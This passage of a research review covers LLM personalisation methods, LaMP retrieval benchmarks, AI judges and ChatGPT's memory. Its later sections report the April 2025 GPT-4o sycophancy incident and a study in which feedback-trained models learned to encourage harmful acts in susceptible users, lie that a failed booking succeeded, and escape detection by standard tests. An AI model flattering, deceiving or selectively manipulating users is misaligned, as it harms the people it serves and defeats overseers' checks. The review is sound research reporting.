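independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the 550 answers are worth about 183. Even if only half of them concerned the base model, 68% would still be well above chance. People probably did prefer FSPO's responses, then, and the open question is why.

The study also leaves out value-laden questions. Participants saw requests for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend or which podcast to try. Singh and colleagues reason that amplifying someone's taste in travel is harmless, but amplifying their political views could create an echo chamber. Leaving those questions out was responsible, but it means the result covers only the easy part of serving people who disagree. They leave adding a safeguard to the method for later work.

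One further test, on PRISM, does include unpersonalised training, real people and contested subjects. FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of new users' choices, compared with 61.7% for IPO. This is hard to reconcile with other results on the same dataset, where LoRe gained much less and Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from individual fitting. PRISM's scores yield several overlapping pairs for one prompt, which may partly explain the difference. If the examples show that a person preferred A to B and B to C, a model can infer that they prefer A to C without learning anything about their taste. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they prevented pairs from the same conversation from appearing in both the examples and the test.

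### Can invented users replace real ones in training?

The practical case for invented users is strong. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier simulator, AlpacaFarm, whose feedback costs about a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers'. A company launching a new feature has no user data yet, and a medical or banking assistant may have good reasons not to collect any. Developers can also invent as many users as they like from groups that surveys rarely reach. But the claim that no suitable human data exist is now weaker, because most annotators in Community Alignment made far more than the nine choices that FSPO needs, though they come from only five countries.

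The invented users may not resemble real people, because the pipeline starts from demographic traits and some of its assumptions are stereotypes. In one of the paper's examples, a cooking video suits a younger, more tech-savvy person, and a recipe book or a class may suit an older one. Singh and colleagues reply that the random choices during refinement allow any combination of tastes, so the users aren't limited to what the language model already believes about people. That is partly right, since a random choice doesn't depend on the user's age. But GPT-4o chooses at random only when it finds the description too vague, so it can still apply a stereotype where it has one.

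The finished users also seem rather alike. Three of the five full descriptions in the paper, those of a journalist, a Swiss financial analyst and an African activist, mention sustainability. The model may have learned what invented users usually care about, which might explain why it gave the travel blogger a concern for the environment that wasn't in her description.

A label can also be consistent without being right, because low entropy means only that GPT-4o would give the same answer again. The journalist, who is 46 and likes learning new skills and sustainable practices, asks for a film for family night. In her label, *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, an independent comedy, is preferred to a documentary about trees, but a real person who fitted her description could easily choose the documentary.

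Two other collections of invented users make different compromises. PERSONA, from 2024, relies on written profiles, as Roleplay does, and so has the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues add that nobody has shown that training on PERSONA, or on PRISM, produces a model that personalises well. PersonalLLM, from 2025, avoids written profiles. Each of its users is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models:

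$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y)$$

where $R_k$ is the score from reward model $k$ and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it. This leaves no room for stereotypes about age or nationality, and the labels are perfectly consistent. But if all ten reward models score the long sleep plan above the single sentence, so does every mixture of them, and the customer who wanted one sentence can't exist in this population. The benchmark is still in use. *PerSPL* (2026), for example, compares personalised reward models on PersonalLLM alongside three other datasets. A high score there shows that a method can recover a user's mixture from a few choices, which is necessary for personalisation but says little about whether real tastes are mixtures of this kind.

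Real users also leave messier evidence. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list facts and preferences about users from their past conversations, then asked people to check them. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the items when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. The most common problem was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that someone "is learning French". FSPO avoids some of this by using only preference pairs, but a service that wanted to collect those pairs without asking customers directly would face the same problem.

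### Do AI judges agree with people about personalisation?

Almost all of FSPO's results rest on the judgements of GPT-4o, which was told to consider a response's quality as well as how well it fitted the user. A response could therefore win by being better in general. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) shows how strongly this can affect a judge. An AI judge was given random user profiles and scored, from 1 to 10, how well responses suited those users. Although none of the models writing the responses had any information about the users, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 4.87, compared with 3.41 for one with 0.8 billion parameters. Telling the larger model to write as if it knew the user well raised its score to 5.48. When the judge had no profile to check against, the same instruction raised the score from 1.90 to 8.89.

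This makes the 72.4% for unpersonalised IPO easier to understand, although GPT-4o was choosing between two responses and not giving marks. Spohn and colleagues' remedy is to make the link between users and their tastes arbitrary. Each invented user has traits $a_u$, such as writing enthusiastically, and a random table $C$ turns these into preferences about the style of answers. In one run enthusiastic users like persuasive answers, and in another they dislike them. If $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for how far response $y$ has style $j$, the reward is

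$$r(u,y) = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)$$

If the model knows nothing about the user, every entry of $C$ is zero on average and independent of the response. An unpersonalised model's expected reward is then exactly zero, however biased the judge is. With a suitably symmetric table, its expected win rate is 50%, so IPO could no longer score 72.4% on such a test.

Personalisation looks harder under these conditions. The best method guessed a user's main preference from two earlier prompts and turned it into an instruction for a 27-billion-parameter model. Leaving out ties, this improved the answers for about 64% of users, compared with 74% when the model received the true preference. Methods that retrieved similar users' preferences improved them for about 54%. The benchmark didn't test FSPO. Its users are also deliberately unlike real people, so it measures how well a method can infer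 tastes but doesn't show whether real people would like the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write personalised answers using facts that human annotators had agreed were relevant. Three annotators compared these with generic answers and judged 54.6% of the personalised ones no better. Every AI judge gave the personalised answers higher ratings than the people did. Several open-weight judges rated answers higher for mentioning the user's details outright, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators were almost indifferent to this.

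The annotators weren't the users, though, and they often disagreed with each other, with a correlation of only about 0.33 between their ratings. The best AI judge's correlation with the human ratings was about 0.37, which is reasonable given how little the humans agreed. So the study is good evidence that AI judges overrate personalised answers, but it can't show how the people who had the original conversations would have felt about them.

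Other studies find close agreement between AI judges and people:

- In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of nine graduate students in 90% of 419 comparisons.
- *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4.1 and human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.
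- In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge looking for narrowly defined faults, such as flattery or irrelevant personal details, agreed with six annotators between 71% and 97% of the time.

In all three, the people worked from the same profile or written guidelines as the judge. They were outsiders applying a rule, and a language model can evidently apply a clear rule much as they do. This agreement supports using GPT-4o to check whether a response fits a description, but it doesn't show that the description captures what a person wants.

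Agreement weakens when the task needs more judgement. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer should have used something about the user and didn't. Two human annotators each caught 94.4% of these errors, and the strongest AI judge caught 63.9%. People caught only 56.3% of cases with too much personalisation, so they are not a perfect standard either. AI judges can also agree with one another more than people do. For the invented students in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two AI judges mostly agreed on which answer each student would prefer, while the paper's two authors agreed on 69.6% of the comparisons they both labelled. Replacing one AI judge with another is therefore a weak check on the first.

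The most relevant test is whether a judge can predict the actual user's verdict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) ran this test with researchers who had tried a system that writes personalised reports on scientific literature. Four AI judges received six worked examples and information about each user, including the user's papers, then predicted which outputs the user had disliked. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The test was deliberately hard, because it paired each disliked output with a liked one in a very similar style. But a judge that stands in for a user needs to make this kind of distinction, and by that standard FSPO's 50 participants are better evidence than its 1,500 invented users.

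## LaMP: retrieving a customer's own history when answering

FSPO learns about customers from their choices between answers, but many services already hold years of a customer's reviews, emails or articles. Retrieval-based personalisation leaves the language model unchanged and copies a few relevant items from this record into the prompt for each request. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and introduces tests for it that researchers still use.

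### One request and five past reviews

Suppose a customer reviews a kettle: "Quick, but the lid is stiff and it leaks." The task is to predict how many stars the customer gave it. The user profile holds five earlier reviews:

| Product | Review | Stars | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Quick and even, and it looks good. | 5 | 0.88 |
| Flask | Keeps coffee hot, but the lid leaks. | 2 | 2.26 |
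| Novel | A slow start and a wonderful ending. | 4 | 0 |
| Lunch box | A handy size, but the lid is stiff. | 3 | 2.26 |
| Running shoes | Comfortable, and delivery was quick. | 5 | 0.88 |

The method has three steps:

1. Turn the request into a search query. LaMP simply uses the text of the new review.
2. Score every item in the profile against the query and fetch the best few, in this case two.
3. Put the fetched items in the prompt, followed by the request.

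The scores in the table come from a simplified version of BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight. If $n$ of the $N$ items contain a word, one common version gives it the weight

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

"Leaks" appears in one of the five reviews and has a weight of 1.386, while "lid" appears in two and has a weight of 0.875. If the reviews are about equally long and no word repeats, a review's retrieval score is roughly the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the query, ignoring small words such as "the". The flask and lunch box reviews rank highest, so the prompt lists them first, with their ratings of 2 and 3, followed by the kettle review. These reviews are evidence that the customer gives low ratings to products with bad lids, so the model will probably predict a 2 or 3.

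Salemi and colleagues also tried fetching the most recent items, and tried Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings and can therefore match "kettle" with "jug". In a variant called fusion-in-decoder, the model reads each fetched item separately and combines them as it writes. This makes room for more items, but the model has to be trained to work this way. Fusion-in-decoder did better on most of the classification tasks and worse on all the writing tasks.

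Searching by subject works better for predicting star ratings than for a chatbot. The customer who wanted one sentence about sleep had earlier chosen short answers about kettles, houseplants, eggs and glasses. These choices show a preference for brevity, but none of them mentions sleep, so BM25 would be unlikely to retrieve them.

### Seven tasks and two ways of dividing the data

LaMP has three classification tasks and four writing tasks:

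| Task | What the model must produce | What the profile contains | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of two papers a researcher cited | The researcher's own papers | 91 |
| Film tags | One of 15 tags for a film | Films the person has tagged | 159 |
| Product ratings | One to five stars for a review | Past Amazon reviews and ratings | 188 |
| News headlines | A headline for an article | The journalist's other articles | 287 |
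| Paper titles | A title for an abstract | The author's other papers | 90 |
| Email subjects | A subject line for an email | The sender's other emails | 81 |
| Tweets | A tweet in the person's style | The person's other tweets | 18 |

For the last task, ChatGPT paraphrased real tweets, and the model has to turn each paraphrase back into something like the original.

The benchmark splits its data either by user or by time. In the user split, nobody appears in both the training and the test data; the table shows the profile sizes for this split. In the time split, a person's latest items become the test questions and older ones form the profile. The time split is closer to real use, because the user split ignores dates when picking test items and so can let the model use a person's later texts to predict an earlier one.

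That may explain some of the results for email. With the split by user, a small fine-tuned model's score for subject lines rose from 0.379 without history to 0.587 with it. With the split by time, it rose only from 0.479 to 0.547. Emails in one thread often share a subject line, so a later reply in the profile could contain the answer.

Averaged over the tasks, retrieval improved the fine-tuned model's results by 23.5% and those of a larger model without fine-tuning by 12.2%. Some of the benefit depends on whose history is retrieved. On citations, the small model was right 51.8% of the time with no history and 53.9% with a random item from anyone's profile. A random item from the researcher's own profile raised this to 59.8%, and the best match raised it to 68.8%. On paper titles, however, a random item from the author's own work did slightly worse than no item, and only a well-matched one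 helped. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

### Overlap with old text is a weak measure

The classification tasks have natural measures, such as the share of correct answers or the average error in stars. For the writing tasks, LaMP uses ROUGE, which counts the words that the model's text shares with what the person really wrote. In its usual form,

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the output} + \text{words in the real text}}$$

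A second version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose a journalist's real headline was "Five ways to sleep better tonight". "Five ways to sleep worse tonight" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83 on both measures. "Get more rest this evening" scores 0, although the journalist might have been happy with it. The real text is only one of many the person could have written or accepted.

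Even a perfect match would only show that the model can imitate someone, and a person who writes long, rambling emails may want short answers from a chatbot. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures leave the user out of the evaluation. They also warn that models may have seen much of LaMP's public text during training, so they included a private collection of emails.

Later benchmarks require longer texts. *LongLaMP*, by Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), covers emails, abstracts, product reviews and posts on a given topic, but the target is still something the person once wrote. *LaMP-QA*, by Salemi and Zamani, instead uses full answers to people's questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, which is much closer to what a chatbot does.

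### Training a retriever on whether its choices helped

Search engines learn from clicks and ratings that mark documents as relevant, but a personal history has no such labels because nobody knows in advance which old review will help the model answer. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, trained the retriever on the quality of the model's answer instead.

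Their method fetches 16 candidates for a request and puts each one in the prompt on its own. The language model, which stays fixed, produces an answer each time, and a score measures how close that answer comes to the person's real one. The scores then become target probabilities for the retriever:

$$p_t(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{score with item } d\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\text{score with item } d'\big)}$$

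Suppose the customer gave the kettle two stars. The worst possible guess is five, an error of three stars, so the method scores a guess of two at 1, three at 0.67 and four at 0.33. If the flask review leads the model to guess two, the lunch box review three and the toaster review four, the targets for these three items are 45%, 32% and 23%. Training moves the retriever's own probabilities towards the targets. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, no item's target can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times another's, so an item that leads to the correct rating is only mildly preferred to one that leads to the worst guess.

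A second version uses reinforcement learning. It samples one item and rewards the retriever according to how much that item improves the answer compared with the untrained retriever's pick. In the example, picking the flask when the untrained retriever would have picked the lunch box earns a reward of 0.33.

No retriever was best for every request, and using no history sometimes worked best. They therefore trained a further model to choose among six options: no history, recent items, BM25, Contriever and the two trained retrievers. Its stronger version lets the language model answer with all six and then picks one answer. These are the results with an 11-billion-parameter model and the split by time, using the first training method for the trained retriever:

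| Task and measure | No history | Contriever | Trained retriever | Choice among six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, % correct | 50.2 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Film tags, % correct | 35.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
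| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.401 | 0.415 | 0.433 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.461 |

The average gain of 5.5% over earlier methods is for the method in the last column. Training the retriever accounts for only part of that gain, and by itself it made almost no difference on film tags and tweets. The rest comes from generating six answers and keeping one, which takes about six times as much computation per request. The same procedure scored lower on every task without the trained retrievers among its options.

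### How much history is enough?

Most retrieval systems fetch the same number of items for every request. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, tested this approach on six of the LaMP tasks, leaving out email. Results were best with five items and got worse with ten. Even with five, 23.2% of outputs were worse than they would have been with no history, and with ten this rose to 31.7%.

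They propose looking for a minimal sufficient profile, the cheapest selection of items that does about as well as the best one available. Their method, ENOUGH, starts with an empty profile and repeatedly decides whether to add another item or stop. It values a profile $S$ as

$$J(S) = g(S) + \beta\,p(S) - \lambda\,c(S)$$

where $g$ is how much more probable the profile makes the person's real answer, $c$ is the number of tokens it adds to the prompt, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The middle term, $p$, measures whether the items are personal. To calculate it, the method replaces an item with one from somebody else's history that has a similar subject, relevance, length and date, and checks how much of the benefit disappears.

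Calculating these values requires the person's real answer, so it is possible only during training. At that stage, the method tries many profiles, and a small controller learns to predict their values. When the system is in use, the controller builds the profile, and the language model then writes its answer once.

ENOUGH beat eight other retrieval methods on every task and measure with both a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, though often by only a point or two. It added an average of 510 tokens to the prompt, compared with 905 for the strongest competing method. The controller seems to stop at about the right time. When Liu and colleagues forced it to add one more item, results improved in 18.0% of cases and worsened in 16.9%. With three more items, they improved in 9.9% and worsened in 35.9%.

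The same experiments give a good idea of which parts of a profile matter. The table shows how much different profiles raised the log probability of the person's real answer, per token, compared with no profile:

| Items in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.041 |
| Closely matched items from other people | 0.024 |
| Items with the recorded actions shuffled | 0.018 |
| Random items from other people | 0.012 |
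| Somebody else's whole profile | 0.005 |

Using matched items from other people kept nearly three fifths of the gain. Much of the apparent personalisation on LaMP therefore comes from showing the model a relevant example of the task, and a smaller part comes from using the person's own history. Pairing the actions, such as star ratings or headlines, with the wrong items reduced the gain more than using other people's matched items did. A profile helps mostly by showing what someone did in a particular situation, and much less by listing the subjects they have dealt with.

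Selecting from a customer's profile also helps when the profile contains values instead of past texts. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) described 152 people by how they ranked basic values, such as security and independence, from a widely used psychological scheme. Giving the model only the values relevant to each question worked better than giving it the full profile.

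Too much personal context can cause problems besides inaccuracy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that adding user profiles and retrieved memories lowered 13 models' scores on tests for three faults. Scores fell by an average of 45.9% for bringing in irrelevant personal details, 41.7% for narrowing the answer to a person's known preferences and 61.7% for flattery. This matters for products such as ChatGPT, whose memory also brings earlier conversations into new ones.

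### Retrieval or a separate model for each user?

A service could instead fine-tune the model on each customer's history. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each user a small set of extra parameters and combined it with retrieval. They compared this with retrieval alone on the 100 LaMP users with the longest histories. Fine-tuning should work best for these users, so the comparison can't show which method is more accurate for an ordinary customer. Fine-tuning for each user also mostly did better in the reward model tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, though separate models needed a lot of data from each user.

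Fine-tuning for each customer is more expensive to run than retrieval. A typical set of extra parameters for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up about 8 megabytes, while the text of an average LaMP review history takes up roughly 0.15 megabytes. For ten million customers, the extra parameters would need about 84 terabytes. A large company can afford that much storage, but it would also have to train every customer's set and load the right one for each request. Retrieval needs only a search through one customer's texts and a longer prompt.

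Retrieval also makes it easier to delete items from a customer's profile. If a customer removes a review, the next search can't find it, whereas a fine-tuned module would still reflect the review until the service retrained it on the remaining items. Deleting everything about a customer is straightforward with either method, unless the service has also trained a shared retriever or language model on customers' histories.

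Fine-tuning and retrieval also carry different privacy risks. A model fine-tuned on personal texts can memorise them, and Salemi and colleagues point to attacks that reveal whether particular data were in a model's training set. Retrieval with an unchanged model avoids this but puts private text into the prompt, which they consider safe only if the service runs the model itself or trusts the company that does. For most services, retrieval is the better starting point, and fine-tuning makes sense mainly for customers with long histories and a consistent writing style.

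### New customers and changed preferences

LaMP's split by user is meant to test users who are new to the model, but these users already have histories. Everyone in the product rating task has written at least 100 reviews, and everyone in the citation task has written at least 50 papers. A customer who has just signed up has an empty profile, so retrieval cannot personalise their answer.

The service could borrow items from similar customers, but it first has to know whom the newcomer resembles. It could also ask a few well-chosen questions, as PReF does. Models don't reliably do this well on their own. *PrefDisco* (Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 leading models on 10 tasks and found that 29.0% of simple attempts at personalisation fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic answer. Generic answers didn't meet individual needs either.

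Long-standing customers pose the opposite problem, because their profiles may be out of date. Suppose the customer who liked one-sentence answers develops insomnia and now wants a detailed plan. A search by subject could retrieve old and new requests together, with nothing to show which still apply. Favouring recent items helps somewhat. In the time-based split, retrieving the most recent items worked best among the simple retrievers for the small model on citations and film tags. But one recent long answer could be an exception, and dates alone can't show whether the customer's preference has changed.

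Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, built a benchmark to test whether models can follow preferences as they change over many conversations. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) goes further by distinguishing between uncertain, established and revised preferences, and tests five ways of prompting eight models to treat them differently. Worked examples helped the models pick the right strategy more than a correct, organised history of the user's preferences did. But even the examples raised the strategy score by only 4.7% when preferences had changed, and lowered it by 3.4% when they were settled. The prompts often just made the models more cautious about everything. Better records are therefore not enough, because the model also has to judge when an old preference no longer applies.

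### Histories without preference labels

Retrieval and preference training have mostly been studied on different data. LaMP records what people wrote, tagged, cited and rated, but not choices between two model answers. PRISM and FSPO's synthetic users have such choices but no long personal history. VPL, PReF and FSPO therefore can't be applied directly to LaMP, and a LaMP retriever has little to search in a file of eight preference pairs.

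One could treat a person's own headline as preferred and a model-generated one as rejected, much as DITTO does with writing samples. This assumes people always prefer their own text, which is reasonable for a ghostwriter but doubtful for a chatbot that answers questions.

*MoF* (2026) brings the two kinds of research closer. It gives each user a set of mixture weights, much as PReF does, but uses them to rank the items in that user's history. It builds its training examples from task instructions and the histories themselves, so it doesn't need preference pairs. When two people in LaMP tag the same film, the method can retrieve different past films for each of them, based on how they have used tags before, and predict different tags. It works with a language model whose parameters the service can't see or change. A person's past tags are a sensible guide to how they will tag a new film, but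 it is less clear that weights learned this way would predict which of two chatbot answers that person would prefer.

A service can also personalise by choosing among finished responses or among models, which researchers call routing. It makes sense to consider the user when choosing, because Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found in *Personalized Benchmarking* that overall rankings of models don't match most users' individual preferences. The subjects people asked about and the style of their requests helped predict which models each person would prefer.

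## ChatGPT: training on thumbs-up ratings and answering from memory

OpenAI uses information from ChatGPT's users in two ways. It has trained the model on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which changes everyone's answers. It also builds a memory from each user's past chats, which changes only that user's answers. Training on clicks contributed to a well-documented failure in April 2025, and researchers have since looked for similar problems with memory.

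### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model it had launched in ChatGPT the year before, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

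The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the simplest form, the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)$$

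The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a plan to quit their job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.7. If thumbs-ups have a quarter of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.675 to 0.55. If another new signal with the same bias takes a further quarter, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.55, although the frank answer would still have won with either signal alone. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts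 reports what happened when it removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

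The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The test also measured side-by-side choices and patterns of use, but a user who enjoys flattery may well choose the flattering answer and return to ChatGPT for more of it.

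OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some versions early.

### Would more personalisation have helped?

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the longer one. It blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and adds that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". OpenAI therefore promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities and ways to give feedback that directly changes their own chats. It also said it was exploring ways to let the public influence the default.

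Encouraging someone's worst impulse is bad for that person even if they click thumbs-up, so the fact that a single default can't suit everyone doesn't explain what went wrong in April. If the problem had been a difference in taste, separating the users who liked the update from those it annoyed would have solved it. A model trained on each user's own clicks would no longer average over different people, but it would still favour agreement. In PRISM-X, tuning on participants' own past ratings made models more sycophantic.

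Explicit controls are more promising because they use people's stated preferences instead of their ratings. A user who would click thumbs-up on praise can still write "tell me when I'm wrong" in the settings. However, this only helps people who expect the model to flatter them.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of training some months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need preference pairs. Another language model rated the answers on behalf of simulated users, and training ran in repeated rounds, as in RLHF.

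They started from a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion parameters and tried four situations:

| Situation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
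| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user goes ahead and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first situation, it is unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice. It recognised these users from background details, such as a description of someone who depends too much on the chatbot, and could still do so when the description didn't call the user gullible.

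Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 1 and bad advice 0, while the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.98. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get an average of 1 by giving the 2% bad advice, so training pushes it to do that. In Brodkey and colleagues' example of users with opposite tastes, a policy that knew each user's type gained in the same way. If ratings are the only information, training can't distinguish between adapting to someone's taste and exploiting their weakness.

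Such behaviour is also hard to detect. A check on randomly chosen users would find bad advice in at most 2% of chats, and a standard test may include no susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to stop the bad advice but improved the test scores. Having another model remove harmful chats from the training data often helped more. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the ticket and began discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to notice.

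Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. OpenAI's accounts describe a general change in GPT-4o's behaviour and don't suggest that it treated susceptible users differently.

### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

Training on people's choices would be dangerous if they nearly always preferred flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested for this preference in three collections of human choices, using an AI judge to score how far each response agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all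 three, the two responses most often got the same score.

Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. But when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, so they are the most similar of the three groups to ChatGPT's users. The results therefore give some support to OpenAI's explanation, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues only examined the choices and didn't train a model on them.

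Replacing users' clicks with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided correcting the user "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model to score well under 20 such sets of instructions, and other copies under instructions that favoured the opposite values. On average, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was small, but it grew steadily during training. They had picked the 20 values because judges applying them seemed likely to favour flattery, but values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions.

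### How ChatGPT's memory works

Memory can affect answers without any training on a user's ratings. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. In April 2024, ChatGPT began to save individual notes during a chat, mostly after strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, it also began to draw on past chats through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version uses only that process. It combines many conversations into one description of the user and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

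The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* explains that ChatGPT's memory of a user is now a prose profile, with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Retrieval on LaMP copies a few of a user's own texts into the prompt, whereas ChatGPT's model can also use conclusions that another process has already drawn about the user.

Users can read a summary of this profile and correct it. But according to OpenAI's help page, the summary doesn't necessarily include everything that memory can use. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting its source. Deleting the remembered information also turns memory off, but it doesn't delete past chats.

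### What the stored memories reveal

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the US, who had used their legal right to a copy of their data and then donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95.4%, among 7,051 memory updates.

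*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts this with a line in OpenAI's help pages, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". The contrast fairly describes who usually starts the process, but OpenAI also explained in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some phrased differently.

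About 28% of the memories studied contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. More than half of the users with memories had at least one containing such protected data, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless users asked. About 52% of the memories described something psychological, such as a belief, a wish or an emotion. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

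GPT-4o did this sorting, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data, so the percentages are approximate. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, but an accurate note about someone's health or fears may be more sensitive than a mistaken one. The study covers the older saved notes. The 2026 system relies even less on requests, and because it combines many chats, it could record patterns that no single chat reveals.

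### The Princeton audit

Political questions are a good test of how memory affects answers, because users disagree but have reason to want the same facts. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested this in people's own accounts just before the US midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

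Participants first answered questions about their politics, and the researchers never passed those answers on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of questions through each person's account. Some were about where Senate candidates stood on an issue, how the current administration's policies had worked out, or what had happened at a local campaign event. Others were requests for voting advice, such as whom to choose in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

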